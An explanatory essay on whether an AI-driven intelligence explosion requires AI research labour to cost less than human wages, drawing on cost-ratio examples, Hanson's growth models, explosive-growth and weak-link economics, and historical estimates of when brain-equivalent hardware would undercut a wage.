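# Does an intelligence explosion require AI work to cost less than human wages?

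## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes that passage and asks how much additional intelligence each round of invested effort produces. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an outcome in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it is usually called takeoff. It could last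 anywhere from weeks to decades, and progress could be steady or could start slowly and finish steeply.

Suppose a company builds an AI system that can do everything one of its researchers does, but running it costs ten times the researcher's salary. The company would get more research for its money by hiring people. It is therefore plausible that AI adds little research while it costs more than the researchers it matches, and that the feedback loop from AI research to better AI can't start until the cost falls below the wage.

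The claim has appeared before. Yudkowsky sketches an "intelligence fizzle", in which people know how to build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann but rarely do, because humans are cheaper. Price is an obstacle in that scenario partly because the easy discoveries have run out, and millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, meaning that each tenfold increase in their number adds the same fixed amount. He also sketches a milder scenario, in which the first and most expensive AIs do a small part of the world's thinking, AI's share grows as it gets cheaper, and economic growth speeds up gradually. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) objected that "human-level AI" is a vague milestone because an AI's skills develop at different rates. The replacement term in her title includes price in the milestone.

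Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also include cost in a definition. They call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". Their definition of self-sustaining acceleration does not mention cost and requires only that AI systems suffice to speed up progress while outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay constant. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time, but the looser, more common sense of the term is close to their self-sustaining acceleration. The dispute is over whether the definition of self-sustaining acceleration should also include a comparison with human wages.

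### The feedback loop

The loop begins when AI systems take over some research work, such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. This has the same effect as hiring more researchers. The larger workforce finds improvements that make the next AI system either more capable, so it can do new kinds of work, or more efficient, so it can do the same work with less computing. Both kinds of improvement enlarge the workforce again. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes the loop as AIs doing research to train smarter models, which then do even more research to train still smarter ones.

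Part of this loop already exists. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The loop won't necessarily accelerate, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more effort. Economists measure this with the returns to research, the number of times AI efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress slows if this number is below one and speeds up if it stays above one, because each doubling of effort then yields more than enough efficiency to double effort again.

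Better chips could also contribute to the loop, but factories take years to build, while a lab can use better software almost immediately. Much of the literature therefore focuses on what Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

### What a unit of AI work costs

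AI companies use computing power, or compute, in several ways that are easily confused. Training compute is used to create a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test ideas for better models, for instance by training many small ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that inference compute is the kind that matters for replacing researchers. It is the AI's counterpart to a salary. Training is closer to an education, except that the company pays for it once and every copy of the model benefits. Experiments are an expense for human and AI researchers alike.

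There is very little public information about the salary part. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on how much AI companies spend on inference for their own research and found none. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The cost per unit of human-level work is the cost of having AI produce, at acceptable quality, what a skilled person produces in an hour. The cost ratio is the AI's cost for a task divided by a person's cost for the same task, and wage parity is a cost ratio of one. A researcher who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* uses a price of about $2 an hour for running an AI chip. At that price, an AI that needed one chip to match the researcher would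 have a cost ratio of 0.008, one that needed 125 chips would be at parity, and one that needed 1,250 would cost ten times the wage. The ratio falls if chips get cheaper or if better software does the same work with fewer chips. To account for software improvements, researchers use the term effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

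The words "at acceptable quality" matter because failed attempts add to the cost of AI work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the standard measure of how much an AI can do on its own, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Suppose an AI has a 50% time horizon of eight hours, an attempt at an eight-hour task costs $200 in inference, and a researcher paid $250 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt. Each success takes two attempts on average and so costs $900, while the researcher would cost $2,000 to do the task unaided. The cost ratio is therefore 0.45, compared with 0.1 if we counted only the inference cost of a single attempt.

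The ratio also depends on how much work the buyer wants done. METR (2026), the evaluation nonprofit where Kwa and colleagues developed the time horizon, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective than an AI agent, counting inference, experiments and labour in dollars. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time it takes to train a small language model. From interviews with two prolific contributors, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. The AI agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, so the better agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets up to a few thousand dollars. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so running one twice does not double the gain. The dollar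 figures are rough, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's set-up used chips inefficiently. But the pattern is enough to show that a model has no single cost ratio. Analysts disagree even about whether AI's hourly cost is rising or falling relative to people's.

The ratio is undefined for some work. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. If an AI is like those students, it couldn't replace Radford at any price. This is why Tadepalli's model treats cheaper AI and more capable AI as separate requirements for an explosion.

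### What $100 million buys

A simple example leaves those complications aside. A lab spends $100 million a year on research labour and employs 200 researchers at $500,000 each. An AI then becomes available that does a researcher's work equally well. The table shows how many researcher-equivalents (AI labour that does the work of one researcher) the same $100 million buys at different prices. It also shows the total research workforce if the lab keeps its staff and finds a second $100 million for AI.

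| Cost of one AI researcher-year | Cost ratio | Researcher-equivalents for $100 million | Total with the 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10 | 20 | 220 |
| $500,000 | 1 | 200 | 400 |
| $50,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| $5,000 | 0.01 | 20,000 | 20,200 |

The number of researcher-equivalents a lab can buy doesn't jump when the price of AI work falls below the human wage. The lab can buy 196 at $510,000 each, just above the wage, and 204 at $490,000 each, just below it. Halving the price doubles the number, whether the price starts above or below the wage.

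The claim is still partly right. A lab with only the first $100 million, able to hire any number of people at $500,000 each, would buy no AI labour until its price fell to that wage. Its research workforce would stay at 200 while the price of AI fell from $5 million to $500,000, then grow without a sudden jump as the price fell further. This assumes the lab has a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of equally good recruits. If the recruits run out, the last column is the better guide, and AI at ten times the wage adds 10% to the workforce.

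In that column, halving the price of AI from $5 million raises the total from 220 to 240, a gain of 9%. Halving it from $500,000 raises the total by 50%, and halving it from $50,000 raises it by 91%. The same proportional fall in price has a larger effect when AI is already cheaper, because AI then makes up more of the workforce. A steady decline in cost would therefore produce a takeoff with slow growth at first and fast growth later, and an observer could easily mistake the acceleration for a threshold.

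A hundred times as many researchers would not make a hundred times as much progress, because all 20,200 would share the chips that 200 people used for their experiments. How far progress falls short depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. When it is below one, the scarcer input limits output however plentiful the other becomes. Whitfill and Wu conclude that the loop fizzles out if the elasticity between research labour and experimental compute is below one.

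### Three readings of the claim

The claim that an intelligence explosion requires AI work to cost less than human wages can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

It can mean that cost parity is necessary, so that no self-sustaining acceleration happens while AI work costs more than human work. A lab whose progress accelerated this way while AI work cost three times as much as human work would refute this. The $100 million example gives the claim some support, since AI labour at many times the wage adds little to a large human staff, but the support weakens as the budget grows. With $1 billion to spend on AI labour at $5 million per worker a year, ten times the wage, the same lab doubles its workforce.

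It can mean that parity is a sufficient condition, so that an explosion follows once AI becomes cheaper than people. This is much harder to believe. Computers became cheaper than people at arithmetic decades ago, and no explosion followed. Even an AI that did all of a researcher's work for $50,000 might increase a lab's workforce only once, from 200 researchers to 2,200. If the AI's price and quality then stayed the same, the workforce would stop growing. Research would be faster for a while, then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

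Or it can mean that falling cost matters, whatever the level. A software improvement that halves the inference compute behind each AI researcher-year doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If those researchers find the next halving sooner than the last one, progress accelerates. This feedback loop can start before AI work costs less than human wages, or reaches any other particular cost. The level of cost still affects how strong the loop is. At $5 million per researcher-year, AI is too small a part of the workforce to find its own next improvement much sooner.

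### Why a buyer may pay more than the wage

The most obvious reason to pay more for AI work than for human work is that skilled researchers are scarce. A lab that doubles its salary offers will mostly hire researchers away from other labs, adding few to the world's total. Finding, hiring and training a hundred people takes months at best, but a lab with a working AI researcher and enough chips can start a hundred copies in an afternoon.

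Speed can be worth even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The company's model Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when engineers would normally have needed two or three days. With that many jobs failing, the days saved are worth far more than the engineers' pay for that time.

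Some buyers care about things other than price. A company that wants to keep a discovery secret has a reason to prefer machines, because any new employee may leave and take what they know to a competitor. A government may care even less about price. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a state seeking that advantage is unlikely to be deterred by a price of $500,000 a year.

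AI may also do work that no person would have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic lists it among work that would not have happened otherwise. At $500,000 a year, that person would have cost $2 million, but this figure doesn't measure what the fixes were worth, since nobody had been willing to pay it.

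The most a buyer will pay for extra work is what that work is worth to it. Cunningham and colleagues use the standard economic result that a firm trying to keep its costs down buys each input until the last dollar spent on it yields as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. The wage matters because hiring a person is an alternative to buying AI work. While a lab can hire freely, it has no good reason to pay $2.5 million for AI work that a $500,000 recruit could do. Once it can't hire freely, it compares the price of AI with the value of the work. If one more researcher-year is worth $3 million to the lab, AI is worth buying at $2.5 million, five times the wage, but not at $5 million. That value falls as the lab buys more, because the most useful jobs get done first, and it can fall below the wage. A lab with no chips to spare for experiments may have little use for another researcher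 even at half the normal wage.

Wages also change. Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and finds that wages eventually converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do. In that economy the cost ratio settles near one after automation, so a ratio near one doesn't mark automation's start. Over a shorter period, competition for scarce researchers can push up their pay. If it rises from $500,000 to $1 million a year, the cost ratio for an AI researcher-year priced at $750,000 falls from 1.5 to 0.75, crossing parity, but $100 million still buys 133 AI researcher-years.

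## Growth models in which machines replace workers once they are cheaper

A lab comparing an AI with a recruit can take the recruit's salary as given, but across a whole economy, machines that do people's work change what people earn. Growth models therefore calculate wages, the number of machine workers and output growth together. The economist Robin Hanson built an early one. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he announced on a mailing list that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more while wages fell as fast as computer prices. The full model followed in 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*.

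### Where the wage enters Hanson's model

The model starts from a production function, a formula that gives total output from the inputs used to make it:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α at 0.25, a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.25%. In this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, more of one input makes every other input more productive.

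Hanson treats labour as the sum of people and machine workers, meaning computers intelligent enough to do a person's job. For example, 100 people and 50 machine workers make 150 units of labour. A machine worker costs the same as a unit of ordinary computing, and that price falls over time.

In this model, machines do human jobs only if they cost no more than human wages, because otherwise investors won't build them. Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $100,000, investors want 5% interest and computer prices halve every two years. Owning the machine then costs $5,000 a year in interest and about $35,000 a year in lost value as computer prices fall. While people earn less than that $40,000 a year, nobody builds machine workers. Once wages reach it, investors build them until wages and machine costs are equal, and the two stay equal from then on.

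Before parity, cheaper computers raise wages because computers and people do different jobs, and each job makes the others more valuable. Hanson gives an example in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. When machines took over car assembly in the 1920s, many more people bought cars, so designing them became more valuable, and the pay of designers and machinists rose. Saddle makers and stable hands lost out because cars replaced their work. In the model, such gains outweigh such losses until parity. After parity, a machine can replace any worker, so no employer pays a person more than a machine costs. A $40,000 wage that halves every two years along with computer prices would fall to $1,250 after ten years. People could still grow richer if they kept a constant share of the economy's capital, since the machines' earnings would go to their owners.

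### How fast the economy grows before and after

For his main estimate, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. In the model, output grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% with them, so its doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The machine workforce more than doubles every year.

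The speed-up happens because investors can add machine workers much faster than the human population grows, and because each new machine worker costs less than the one before. Hanson's growth formula shows how much the speed-up depends on this fall in cost. The first row below is his estimate, and the other rows use the same formula with slower price declines.

| Computer prices | Growth before machine workers | Growth after |
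|---|---|---|
| Halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% |
| Halve every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| Halve every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |

If wages rose to meet a constant machine cost, growth would rise from 2.9% to 4.3%, far short of an explosion. Machines can start replacing workers once they cost the same, but most of the extra growth comes from how fast machine prices keep falling.

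Even 45% growth in Hanson's model is not an intelligence explosion. The economy grows at a new steady rate, machines do no research, and technology improves at a pace Hanson fixes in advance.

The sudden jump also comes from the simplifying assumption that computers become equally good at every human job at once. Hanson relaxes this assumption by ranking jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs at the bottom and people do the rest. If a person is three times as productive as a computer in some job, the computer takes over when it costs less than a third of the wage. Each job therefore has its own price at which computers take over, and automation moves up the ranking as computers get cheaper.

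The change can still be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. In IEEE Spectrum, he compares falling machine costs to water rising over a landscape of tasks. A wide plateau, where people's advantage is about the same across many tasks, floods almost all at once. He expected a plateau if the first intelligent machines were simulations of individual human brains, since their relative abilities would be close to ours. AI systems with the uneven skills that Grace described would more likely take over tasks piecemeal.

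### How AI profits buy more AI

Hanson assumes that investors always have the money for a machine worker that earns at least what it costs. An AI company has to get that money from somewhere, such as its own earnings. It runs an AI on chips and sells the AI's work for slightly less than a person would charge. If the work earns more than the chips cost to run and replace, the company makes a profit. It spends the profit on more chips, which run more copies of the AI and earn more profit.

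Suppose an AI worker earns $100,000 a year, about the same as the person it replaces. Each year the company spends 10% of the price of that worker's chips on electricity and upkeep, and another 20% on replacing worn-out chips. It spends the rest of the $100,000 on additional chips.

| Price of chips for one AI worker | Yearly cost | Cost ratio | Yearly growth of the AI workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
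| $400,000 | $120,000 | 1.2 | −5% |
| $333,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 0.6 | 20% |
| $100,000 | $30,000 | 0.3 | 70% |
| $50,000 | $15,000 | 0.15 | 170% |

The workforce in this loop grows only if the cost ratio is below one. Growth is slow at first and speeds up as chips get cheaper. If the ratio is above one, the company doesn't earn enough to replace its worn-out chips.

The threshold depends on what the AI earns, which can differ from the wage. If customers pay $150,000 for the same work because the AI delivers it overnight, the company in the first row grows by 7.5% a year even though its AI costs 20% more than a person. If rival AI companies undercut one another, the AI earns less than the wage and has to be cheaper still. Outside investors can also keep a loss-making company growing for years if they expect chip prices to fall, but then the loop depends on their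 funding and doesn't sustain itself.

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) describes what limits growth when investments become very profitable. Growth ordinarily depends on the return people demand for postponing consumption, but in a fast-growth mode the world's total wealth limits investment. An AI workforce that could grow by 170% a year would soon reach that limit, unless chip factories held it back first.

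Cunningham and colleagues include the loop in their model of AI progress, where more capable AI raises output, and output pays for more chips and data. They note that "output" can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue, and they consider it self-evident that the loop is already running through companies' revenue. The loop can speed up progress without better algorithms, since the extra chips can train more capable models, but they expect it to work more slowly than the loop through AI research.

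One company's growth barely affects wages, but if AI workers filled the whole economy, wages could fall, and the AI workers' earnings would fall with them. If the chips for each AI worker cost $100,000, the AI workforce in the example grows by 70% a year while each AI worker earns $100,000. Growth drops to 20% if earnings fall to $50,000, and to zero if they fall to $30,000. The loop then continues only if chips keep getting cheaper or AI work becomes more valuable. Hanson's economy after parity is in this position, where earnings equal costs and growth depends mostly on falling prices.

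How far wages would fall is disputed. An essay from the research institute Epoch AI argues that extra workers are worth less when they share the same factories and roads. If the exponent on labour is 0.6, for instance, ten times as many workers with the same capital would cut wages by 60%. But AI workers could also build factories and invent better technology, which would raise wages. The author expects those gains to outweigh the downward pressure for a while, until physical limits such as land and energy constrain them. Wages could eventually fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be too little to feed a person. The author puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These odds are a personal judgement, since the model gives a direction but no dates.

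The essay also answers the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain by specialising and trading, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

### Adding research to the loop

In a variation that comes closer to an intelligence explosion, Hanson assumed that technology improved and computer prices fell with experience, so faster production led to faster improvement. He chose the learning rates so that the economy still doubled every 16 years before machine workers arrived. Lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, to represent machines taking over a small part of people's work, cut the doubling time to 13 months. At 0.24, with machines doing only about 4% of the work people had done, steady growth was no longer possible and the economy kept accelerating.

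*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models technological progress as the result of research instead of learning from experience. The model connects several sectors, including AI software, computer hardware and the rest of the economy. Research in one sector can make research in another more productive, as when better chips help people develop better AI. Higher output also funds more research and computing. But new ideas get harder to find, which slows growth. If the feedback loops together are strong enough to outweigh this effect, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

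The same four economists state the condition more simply for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth is explosive if each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. This depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. The share of tasks matters because nobody can invest in more people the way they can invest in more chips. Each automated task moves some work from people, whose numbers grow slowly, to AI, which grows with investment.

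They estimate that surprisingly little automation is needed. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and 13% makes growth explosive. Each additional increase in automation raises growth by more because the feedback loops reinforce one another. Hanson's variation works similarly. Its growth rate is a fraction whose denominator shrinks as machines take over more work, so the rate changes little at first and then rises sharply as the denominator nears zero.

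Automating a task in computer hardware research does several times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, or about ten times as much according to the economists' summary. This is because hardware research has historically met much weaker diminishing returns than research elsewhere. In their simplest simulation, all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere are automated, and output becomes infinite within six years.

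That date is not a forecast, because the simulation leaves out bottlenecks and an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach its explosive phase. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also raises a mathematical objection to infinite growth. Growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time taken by each trip around the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. A loop that always includes a year of factory construction can still produce faster-than-exponential growth, but it can't produce infinite growth by any particular date.

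Ord also points out that this type of model describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. In these models, the AI already matches people at research, and progress comes from running more of it on the same computing power, so each unit of human-level work keeps getting cheaper.

The hardware loops might be powerful even without the others. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 65% chance that better chip technology would sustain acceleration on its own once AI does the research. For chip production, where AI helps to make more chips, the estimate is about 80%, compared with about 50% for software alone. These estimates are also judgements, and a loop that is more likely to sustain itself can still be slower.

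### Whether a wage condition survives

Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth that doesn't include wages, but wages affect one of its inputs, the share of tasks that are automated, which their calculation takes as given. A firm minimizing its costs gives a task to AI only when AI does it for less than people would. If AI could do half of all tasks but was cheaper than people in only 5% of them, the automated share would be about 5%, well below the 13% threshold.

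For the economy to cross the threshold, AI still has to cost less than human workers in roughly an eighth of tasks, or in fewer if those tasks include much of hardware research. AI could cost ten times the human wage in all other tasks and the economy would still cross it.

The dollar-for-dollar test also includes benefits that the buyer of AI work doesn't receive. When AI finds a better chip design, much of the gain goes to other companies that use the chips. A government that has hired all the researchers it can find might therefore pay more than their wage for AI research, while a private firm would usually stop buying sooner.

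### The weak-link objection

The 8% and 13% figures depend on the Cobb-Douglas form, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. This form has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough output from automated tasks can always make up for slow growth in the others. If AI takes over 13% of tasks and does a thousand times as much of each, while people carry on with the rest as before, total output under Cobb-Douglas rises to about 2.5 times its previous level. Another thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 2.5 again. With an elasticity of one half, output rises by 15% and then barely grows, because the other 87% of tasks limit total output. If the displaced workers move into those tasks, the gain rises to 32%, but there is still a ceiling.

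Hanson's model has the same weakness. When he permanently reserved a fifth of human labour's original weight for people, the economy doubled every 27 months instead of every 18. Tasks that only humans could do slowed growth somewhat but did not cap it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such weak links will restrain growth for a long time. They measured past automation in key sectors of the US economy and found that, within individual tasks, machine productivity grew at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Economies gained from automation mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Markus' Academy's summary of their work, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), this accounts for around half of past growth.

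Their simulations are far less dramatic than a singularity in six years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay critical of the paper, puts the projected gain in output by 2040 at 4%, with signs of a growth explosion appearing only in the next century, if at all. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. On this view, growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links, far more than 13% of tasks.

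Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter but reply that the set of human tasks needn't stay fixed. If AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, each bottleneck disappears before it can slow growth much, and growth can still become explosive. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) supports part of this reply with a model in which machines get better at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks depend heavily on one another, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, which are the bottlenecks. Machines eventually do every task, provided that their productivity rises without limit as data accumulates. But this could take a very long time, so the result doesn't contradict Jones and Tonetti's dates.

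The disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will take over the remaining tasks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) looks at Jones's fastest scenario, in which annual economic growth reaches 13% by 2040. Its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and growth to reach at least 30% by then. Jones and Tonetti have decades of supporting data, but the data come from machines that each did a narrow set of tasks. Their critics are right that a general AI able to learn most jobs might break the pattern, but they can't point to a measured rate of automation that would produce 30% growth.

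Cost matters here too, since a task can be a weak link either because AI can't do it or because using AI for it costs too much. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that when computing power is limited, people can keep some jobs because automating them would cost a large but finite amount. A cost above today's wages wouldn't necessarily protect those jobs, however, because a weak link raises the pay of the people who do it. Suppose the elasticity is again one half, and AI makes the output of 90% of tasks practically unlimited. The wage for the other 10% then rises a hundredfold, even if everyone moves into those jobs. An AI that could do them for fifty times the original wage would cost half as much as a worker. If AI took over those last tasks as well, no bottleneck would support wages, and they would fall towards the cost of running the machines.

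## Estimates of when brain-equivalent hardware would cost less than a wage

Hanson's model describes an economy in which machine workers have become as cheap as people, but it doesn't estimate when that would happen. For decades there were no machine workers to price, so forecasters priced the nearest substitute, hardware with as much computing power as a human brain. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, calculated the hourly cost of that much computing, and compared it with an hourly wage. If the hardware cost more than the wage, they extended the trend in computer prices to estimate when it would cost less.

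### A machine brain for $1,000 or $1 million

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 trillion instructions per second.

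The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and had a few percent of that power. Moravec doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a person when people were plentiful and physicists needed the machine for simulations. He wrote that human-like machines would make economic sense "only when they cost less than humans", and suggested a price of about $1,000 for their "brains". He expected computers with enough power to reach that price in the 2020s.

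Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, argued for a threshold a thousand times higher, about $1 million for a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and lasts three years. Three years contain about 26,000 hours, so the computer would do $1.3 million of work if it ran around the clock, about $1 million at 18 hours a day, and $312,000 at 40 hours a week. Even at 40 hours a week, a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer would cost 16 cents an hour, about one three-hundredth of the wage.

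Others had reached similar figures. *Hardware Progress* (Brown, 2002) replied to a mailing-list post that put the "economic crossover" at a computer price of $3 million. The post assumed that the computer works five times as many productive hours as a professional who costs $120,000 a year, and that its owner wants to recover the price in five years.

Moravec's own model also has AI matching a researcher's cost at a price far above $1,000. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year and the cost of computing halves every year. In year 20 the workstation can first run a human-level AI, which then costs the same as the researcher. If the field fired 99% of its researchers and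 bought supercomputers for the rest, it would have powerful enough hardware in year 14, but Moravec thought few uses would be worth $10 million a year. At the year-20 price, three years of AI work cost $300,000, or 300 times his $1,000.

Moravec's $1,000 threshold seems to be based more on the computers AI researchers could expect to have than on the price at which replacing a worker would save money. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer, by the mid-1980s for a $10,000 machine, and later for a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030. Over the same years, his estimate of the brain's computation rose from one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second. He kept lowering the price because AI researchers never got the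 money for anything bigger.

### Grace's crossing dates

Grace converted several estimates of the brain's computing power to floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), a measure of arithmetic speed, so that they could be compared. In 2015 a dollar bought about ten trillion FLOPS for an hour. Moravec's estimate converts to roughly 30 trillion FLOPS, so hardware equivalent to a brain cost about $3 an hour. Grace also priced an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and three by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating a brain at different levels of detail.

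Computer prices had been falling tenfold about every four years. The last column of the table extends that trend to the year when each brain equivalent would cost $100 an hour, the wage Grace used for comparison.

| Brain estimate | FLOPS | Hourly price in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
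| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical activity | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

These dates assume that the price of hardware falls tenfold every four years. A price of $100,000 is a thousand times the wage, so it would take 12 years to fall to the wage. Moravec's figure of $3 is about a thirtieth of the wage, or one and a half factors of ten below it, so the price would have equaled the wage about six years before 2015, in 2009.

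The choice of wage has little effect on these dates. Doubling it to $200 an hour brings each date forward by about 14 months, while the dates for the lowest and highest brain estimates are 46 years apart. A looser cost limit has a larger effect. In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed a definition of human-level AI that allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the median worker in the same job. On Grace's trend, hardware would meet that limit 16 years before its cost matched the wage.

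The dates also depend on how the brain's performance is measured. *Costs of human-level hardware*, from AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's estimates, includes a comparison of how fast brains and computers move information. By that measure, brain-equivalent hardware cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour in 2015, and Grace's trend would bring it down to $100 an hour between about 2022 and 2028.

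AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) cast doubt on the price trend, finding that the cheapest hardware was getting ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, brain-equivalent hardware would start to cost less than a wage between 2045 and 2063 rather than in 2027. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) combined ranges for the brain's computation, current prices and future price declines. It gave a 30% chance that brain-equivalent hardware already cost no more than a person, a 45% chance that this would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would happen later.

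Progress has since sped up again. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or tenfold every 5.8 years. Its figures allow a rough update of Grace's prices, assuming the average chip sold at the end of 2025 runs at full speed for three years and uses the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Hardware that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain would then cost about a cent an hour, Kurzweil's about $4, and the simplest of Sandberg and Bostrom's simulations about $430. If performance per dollar kept growing by 49% a year, the last figure would fall to $100 around 2029, close to Grace's date. The true costs are higher, because these figures leave out electricity and buildings and no chip runs at full speed all the time.

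### Cheap hardware without human-level AI

If Moravec's estimate was right, the hardware for a human mind became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in 2009. Six years later there was still no human-level AI. Grace remarked that if hardware also mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". So either the brain needs more computation than Moravec thought, or cheap hardware is not enough to produce human-level AI.

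Moravec's number may be too low. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) notes that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate motion and signal that something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need at least 10,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed, although they may use more than the task requires.

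But Carlsmith's own best guess leads to the same conclusion about hardware. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPS is enough to match the brain, given the right software. At Grace's prices, that much computing cost $100 an hour in 2015, the same as the wage in her comparison. By 2020, ten AI chips costing $10,000 each could supply it for about $4 an hour over three years. Human-level AI didn't exist then either. The neuroscience is far from settled, so this is not proof, but the case that cheap hardware is not sufficient no longer depends on Moravec's estimate alone.

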